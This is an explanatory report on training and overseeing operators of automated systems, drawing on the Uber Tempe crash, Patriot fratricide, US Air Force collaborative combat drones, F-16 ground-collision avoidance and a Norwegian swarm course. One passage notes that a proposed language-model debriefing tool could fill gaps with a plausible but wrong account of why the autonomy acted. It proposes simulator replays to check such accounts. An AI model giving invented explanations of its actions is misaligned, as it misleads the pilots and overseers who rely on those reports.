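At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in detail in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

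The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk and never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop within its normal braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The car waited another second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.

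The operator had been looking down for most of that time. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the drive, not counting stops, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB ruled out the operator's lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. She had since completed the same test route 73 times with the car driving itself, and she and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

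The operator would also have had enough time to stop. The car detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, with nothing blocking the view. A driver at 45 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 200 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Teaching the operator more about how the software failed would not have helped, because she wasn't watching the road. Experience may even have made her less attentive. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The 73 runs could teach her more about the car, but every one that passed without a serious problem also gave her another reason to think she didn't need to watch it.

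Uber could have counteracted this but had weakened its safeguards. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Cameras in the cars could show what operators were doing, but Uber rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

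Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, went back to two operators per car, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also revised its training and began recertifying operators every year. Of these changes, only those to training depend mainly on what operators learn.

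The Patriot crews, by contrast, had to judge within seconds whether to believe a display, after training that had left out a known weakness. Attention still mattered, though. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even a programme that trains its operators well should therefore limit the length of their shifts and check that they are watching.

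### How much would better training have helped?

Investigations are good at showing how an accident happened. The loss of the F/A-18 required radar interference, an ambiguous order and launchers in automatic mode, a combination few experimenters would have thought to test. Investigators can also find warnings that people ignored. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defence and argued unsuccessfully for caution with Patriot's automatic mode. After 2003, a specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

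Hawley wrote the paper 11 years before the incidents, so its accuracy is not due to hindsight. But one good prediction doesn't show how often such warnings come true, because nobody goes back to check warnings about systems that never failed. Hawley writes that specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of error people will make with a system, but not when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

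It is much harder to say what better training would have prevented. The Army's boards had no group of well-trained crews to compare with the ones involved. Better knowledge of the system's modes might have saved the F/A-18, but so might Weapon Safe, a control the Army added later. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that this control prevents the system from firing at a target until an operator explicitly agrees, even if nobody remembers which mode the system is in. In the Tornado's case, even an expert crew would have had only a few seconds to find the mistake.

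Hawley has become less confident about training. In 2007, he and Mares set out in detail how to train Patriot crews for adaptive expertise. By 2017, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise nearly autonomous weapons, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. He still considers a high level of expertise essential, but not enough to make such systems safe.

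A later war in which Patriot hit no friendly aircraft would not prove that training had improved either. If training had not improved and 18% of engagements still hit friendly aircraft, there would be an 11% chance that 11 engagements in a row hit none.

The Army came close to making the deliberate comparison needed to answer this question. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School gave soldiers from an operational Patriot unit a trial course with expert instructors, repeated practice and feedback. Hawley calls the results positive but mentions no comparison group. Afterwards, units could buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its teaching around this kind of practice.

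The Army updated the software several more times. In 2017, DOT&E reported that training had still not adequately prepared operators for complex engagements in the test of PDB-8, as in the tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. The following year, DOT&E nevertheless concluded that the data supported putting PDB-8 into service. Because crews were inadequately trained in the operational tests of all four versions, none of those tests could show how a well-prepared crew would have performed.

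## Operators inside current test programmes

Patriot crews repeatedly reached operational tests without enough training. The US Air Force has created a unit of operators who work with prototypes of its newest aircraft while the manufacturers are still developing them. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that will take orders from fighter pilots flying nearby. The operators are gaining experience years before the aircraft enter service and have already influenced the design. But the Air Force has published little about how well the operators can predict what the aircraft will do.

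### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Air Force established the Experimental Operations Unit in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. Its commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, had by then spent about two years working out what it should do. At a February 2026 panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, he said new equipment typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach crews. His unit aims to cut this to two or three years, partly by learning how to use collaborative combat aircraft before the first production models arrive.

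General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A aircraft and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. Each aircraft carries flight software, which keeps it safely in the air, and separate "mission autonomy" software, which makes the decisions a pilot would make in a fight. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply competing versions of the mission software.

In April 2026, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit operated the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They used a laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports. Anduril said a handful of maintainers with a few days of training were enough to keep the aircraft flying. No engineer or test pilot controlled any of the flights, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit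 accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The squadron responsible for developmental testing led the base's support for the exercise, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026).

The unit then gained experience elsewhere. In June, it helped with a trial in which airmen refuelled an MQ-28, a similar drone first developed for Australia, at an improvised base on the Pacific island of Rota, according to The Aviationist's *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (2026). In July, it flew both American types from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where the drones shared the local airspace with crewed aircraft and took part in simulated combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026).

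In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave broad tactical orders and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the manoeuvres. In early December, two aircraft of each type flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. The Air Force had already ordered both types into production, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026).

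An operator who controls a drone from a laptop learns how it takes off and responds to new orders, but not whether she could supervise it from a cockpit while flying her own aircraft and watching for enemies. Apart from demonstrations with stand-in drones, the public evidence on that harder job comes mainly from the October flight, which involved one pilot and one drone.

Simulators can provide far more practice. In C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says that simulators with a human in the cockpit are the best way to learn to use CCAs, because pilots can complete more trials. He says that pilots with CCAs easily beat pilots without them in simulated battles and lose no crewed fighters. But if the simulated drones follow orders more reliably than the real ones, these battles will also teach pilots to rely too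 much on the real drones.

### Seeing it work hundreds of times

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, told the panel that pilots at first wanted to see every piece of information and control every detail of what the drone did. After watching it perform a task hundreds of times in a virtual environment, he said, they asked for less information and gave it short orders, like plays in American football. Helfrich said his team had expected this change.

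The pilots may have learned which information matters, or they may have stopped looking for trouble because they hadn't seen any, as the operator of the Uber test car apparently did. Even after 300 successful runs, the failure rate could be as high as 1%. To tell the two explanations apart, testers could plant a failure that only the discarded information would reveal, then see whether pilots ask for it again in time.

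Helfrich also reports that the mission software behaved in real flights as it had in the virtual environment, although his team is still learning how to account for wind. This suggests that what pilots learn in the simulator will be useful in the air. However, a few flights that go as expected can't show whether the software will also match its simulated behaviour in unusual conditions, when operators most need to know what the aircraft will do.

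Jensen and Brigadier General David Epperson, commander of the Air Force Warfare Center, say that trust comes from repeatedly seeing the aircraft do what they expected. But repetition builds resolution only if some of the runs go wrong.

People other than the fighter pilot directing a drone also need this knowledge. Jensen expects that dozens of people may interact with one CCA in a day, as pilots hand it over to one another. A pilot who hands over a drone may never find out whether the plan she gave it worked, so she may not get the feedback she needs to learn from it. Pilots who never control a CCA also have to know that it will stay at its assigned altitude, and Jensen describes formations with as many as 150 other aircraft.

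### Learning software that changes overnight

The Air Force pays the software companies to act on operators' feedback. Ideally, Jensen says, a pilot who dislikes something the aircraft did would report it after landing and find corrected software installed the next morning. Kendall describes a similar routine for an AI-flown F-16, in which testers ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software between flights.

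This is a good way to improve an aircraft, but it makes each version hard to evaluate. If a version makes four flights before the next one replaces it, and all four go well, its failure rate could still be as high as 53% on that evidence alone (1 − 0.05^(1/4)).

Operators also have to keep up with software changes. In February, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's without landing. Jensen says the versions are not equally good at everything, so an operator needs a mental model of each one and has to remember which is in control. In 2003, a Patriot director lost track of his system's mode and gave an order that destroyed a friendly aircraft. Epperson said "We're not there yet" when the panel's host asked how the Air Force would train people to adapt as the software improves.

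### Asking the software why

After a flight, pilots keep asking a wingman why she made a mistake until they know whether she misread the situation, made a bad decision or carried out a good one badly. In the early CCA demonstrations, software engineers had to search through code and results to find out why the autonomy had done something. Jensen's unit soon decided that this would be useless in a pilots' debriefing. He wants to be able to ask a large language model what the autonomy did at a particular moment and why. The unit is working on this with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others, while Helfrich's team finds out which parts of the software's logic it can record.

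The request for a debriefing tool is a good example of what early operators contribute, because they noticed the need while there was still time to build one. The tool could also give trainees some of the process feedback that would otherwise have to come from an expert.

But different software flew the aircraft, so the language model would have to reconstruct the reasons for its actions from recorded data, and it could fill gaps in the record with a plausible story. In one of the experiments on AI advice, students accepted wrong answers much more often when the adviser could argue for them. A pilot who is told that her wingman turned back because it was low on fuel may have no reason to doubt that explanation.

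Testers can check an explanation such as "the wingman turned back because fuel was low" by replaying the flight in a simulator with more fuel. If the wingman still turns back at the same point, low fuel was not the reason, or not the only one. A programme could test a random sample of explanations this way and tell operators how many passed. Human pilots also give mistaken accounts of their decisions, but testers can't check those accounts this way because they can't rerun a pilot's flight with only one detail changed.

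### Whether operators need a manual

Someone recently asked Jensen's unit whether it needed a guidebook and training syllabus for the tablets that pilots use to command the aircraft. The unit replied that nobody has a manual for their smartphone and that the tablet should be just as easy to use.

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published in War on the Rocks, a test pilot who has flown with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) argues for more guidance. The pilot recalls that a single keystroke made the job less like flying and more like handling a dog. Test pilots learn to stop when a machine surprises them, but a CCA can do something unexpected that is also correct. Existing manuals and directives don't teach operators to tell these surprises from mistakes. The pilot proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft using the same software. It would rate a task by how hard it is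 for the agent rather than for a human, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

Jensen and the test pilot could both be right, because a tablet can make it obvious how to send an order without showing whether the aircraft will carry it out well. Holt, the operator who knew which runs were hard for his system, already knew the most important content of an agent manual. The probabilities in such a manual are hard to fill in for a new aircraft, because someone has to measure them for each condition and check them again after each update.

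Jensen says that managing drones while flying puts a high cognitive burden on pilots, though he expects it to fall as the autonomy improves. US Army helicopter crews have the same problem. Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* reports that Major General Cain Baker, who heads Army aviation training, thinks multiple tablets and data feeds overload crews. He wants drones that coordinate among themselves and behave in ways crews can anticipate, as the crews of scout helicopters once did. Drones that report less often would leave pilots more attention for flying but give them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

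### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic system

Programme leaders' statements show what they hope operators will learn. Researchers asked pilots themselves about an older system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began installing in its operational F-16s in 2014. The system predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

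*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service. Pilots generally accepted the system, and their trust grew as they learned that it performed reliably and had saved lives. They also kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame its faults on hardware. The researchers judged the pilots' trust appropriate, but comparing pilots' predictions with what the system then did would test this more firmly than interviews can.

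A related study by Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots*, found that novices trusted the system about as much as veterans did but were more prone to complacency. The veterans may have been more careful because of their experience or because they had learned to fly without the system. The result shows that groups with similar trust in a system can differ in how carefully they are likely to watch it.

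The F-16 system had advantages that a CCA lacks. It does one job, at moments that are easy to recognise afterwards, and saving a pilot who would otherwise have hit the ground is convincing evidence that it works. Hundreds of pilots were also flying with it, so stories about it could spread between squadrons. A CCA does many jobs, and its poor decisions may go unnoticed when a mission succeeds. Operators may therefore come to trust it just as steadily, but on weaker evidence.

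### The case for speed and the case for independent tests

Officials have a good argument for involving operators early. Epperson points out that under the traditional sequence, crews would develop trust in the aircraft only after receiving it. Early operators also find problems while the design is easy to change, and General Dale White, another senior officer in the programme, says that their data will help plan the next batch of aircraft. Delay would also do harm if war broke out before the aircraft were ready. Kendall recalls a young fighter pilot who welcomed the drones because he expected them to save pilots' lives.

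Whether to field an incomplete system now or wait for a better one depends on what is missing. A drone with less range than planned can still be very useful, but one that sometimes strays into another aircraft's path could be worse than no drone at all. Helfrich says that an 85% solution today is "infinitely better" than a 100% solution that never arrives, but the usual alternative is a better system that arrives later.

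The Air Force's new approach also puts less emphasis on checking requirements. Jensen told the panel that in experimental operations, his unit would be learning and trying out ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements". He did not mention initial operational testing, a normal step for Air Force programmes, and White told reporters that the omission was deliberate. White prefers to call the unit's flying "operator orientation". The manufacturers and a test squadron still check the requirements in developmental tests.

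On 6 April, during the week of the Edwards exercise, General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off. The company traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. It changed the software before flights resumed. Knowing the mission software better would probably not have helped an operator prevent the accident. Engineers have to find such faults by comparing the software's calculations with the real aircraft.

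The unit is also badly placed to judge the finished system, however honest its members are. They help shape the software and write the tactics, so they would be evaluating their own work. They are unlikely to be typical users, since Jensen and the F-35 pilot who helped him set up the unit have both been weapons school instructors and worked in operational testing. Kendall worries that the Air Force could use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat from the programme, and anyone who shares that worry has a reason to play them down.

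Independent testers are trying to keep up by attending the operators' exercises. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which is separate from the unit, observed the Creech exercise under a new, faster procedure. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the center's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, wants to use data from such exercises to inform fielding decisions well ahead of the normal process. The data should work well for questions such as how often the aircraft need repairs, but it is less suited to finding rare failures, because operators developing tactics probably won't choose the scenarios most likely to expose a weakness.

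The Air Force's account of the April exercise refers to "a series of sorties" but doesn't give the number of sorties or operators, or how often the aircraft surprised them. It also includes no measure of the operators' skill and no comparison with people without the same experience. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the unit's members have become experts or are simply familiar with the aircraft.

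Independent testers could check whether time in the unit helps operators predict what the aircraft will do. They could draw lots to decide which recruits start in January and which in June. In May, both groups would watch the same recorded flights, stopped at critical moments, and predict the aircraft's next action. Any clear difference between the groups would then be due to five months in the unit. If ordinary fighter pilots took the same test, the Air Force would also learn how much its future crews have to catch up.

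### Fifteen hours of training in Norway

Norway has published more detail about how it trains operators for a new system. *Certifying Unmanned Systems* (Stensrud, Berby and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-day course for the surveillance swarm mentioned earlier, held from 29 January to 2 February 2024. The trainees came from special forces units and had to read the operator's manual, including its list of the system's limitations, before the course.

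Each flight in the course adds one learning objective. On the first day, trainees fly one drone by hand within sight and learn to use the simulator. They then move on to the swarm, emergency procedures, missions and flying in the dark. On the third day, they also get an introduction to how the machine works internally and what this means in practice. Trainees work in pairs. One directs the mission and the other controls the vehicles, and they swap roles halfway through. In a practice exam, each team had to watch a road and search an area at the same time, while a loudspeaker announced what the drones had detected.

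Stensrud and colleagues recorded the hours spent on each activity and proposed a different balance for future courses:

| | Hours recorded | Share of recorded hours | Share in the proposed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 8 | 53% | 30% |
| Simulator | 4 per team | 27% | 20% |
| Flying | 3 per team | 20% | 50% |

The proposed course would therefore give much more of its time to flying. The two sets of shares may not be fully comparable, because teams had to take turns with the drones, so a day set aside for flying includes a lot of waiting. Stensrud and colleagues recommend the simulator partly because trainees can practise on it while others fly. They also cite research in which drone pilots flew better after practising in a simulator.

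To pass, a trainee must show that she understands the system and can operate it safely and responsibly. Fifteen hours may well be enough for that, but the exam doesn't appear to test whether she can predict when the swarm will miss a target. The practice exam was also harder for some teams than others because the weather changed during the afternoon. Stensrud and colleagues rely on observations, interviews and written feedback from trainees, and report no exam scores or comparison with a different course. Their account shows that a short course for a swarm is practical and that users found the simulator helpful, but the 50/30/20 split is a recommendation based on experience.

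The swarm was already in use when the course took place, and the Norwegian aviation authorities were involved in approving both the system and its operators. Stensrud and colleagues report that keeping the swarm in a laboratory, away from its users, leads to poor performance in the field. They agree with the American officers on this point.

### What twelve experts could tell a training company

Surveys of experts may be a quick way to find out what operators need to learn, but the respondents can come from a narrow group. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people with military command experience, conducted to help design a simulated environment for research on training human-AI teams. Of the 13 people invited, 12 completed the survey. All were employees of Sonalysts, the company that ran it.

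The experts wanted tasks in which teams process a lot of incoming information and make complex decisions. They were happy for these tasks to resemble military work without copying it. McCarthy and colleagues had in mind a planned American network that would link sensors from all the armed services and probably need AI to handle the data. When they asked how teams in this network were organised, five of the 12 experts gave some version of "I don't know". Seven thought a standard description of military decisions (observe, orient, decide, act) suited the network well.

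Seven out of 12 experts is weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, the true share among all such experts could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The "don't know" answers are more revealing, because people with long experience of military command couldn't describe how a planned system would organise command. But the survey was about how to build a research tool and didn't test any training, so it can't show which methods work.

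McCarthy and colleagues also reproduce a research timetable that the Air Force commissioned from the US National Academies in 2021. It puts training that calibrates people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away, or roughly 2027 to 2031. The Air Force plans to field its first CCAs towards the end of the decade, so the research on training their operators may be ready at about the same time as the aircraft.

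### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing and training that helps operators and commanders understand the capabilities and limits of a weapon's autonomy. It doesn't set training hours or a pass mark, so a military service could comply with either a short briefing or months of difficult scenarios. The directive is mainly about weapons that will be fielded, and it doesn't specify how much a test player should know before a test begins.

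Under the British government's code of practice for road trials of automated cars, safety drivers should have skills beyond ordinary driving and an excellent understanding of what the technology can and can't do. The code is guidance, so each organisation largely decides how to train its drivers and check what they know. Uber's operator in Tempe might well have met a similar standard of knowledge but wasn't watching the road before the crash, so a company that follows such guidance also has to check that its drivers are watching.
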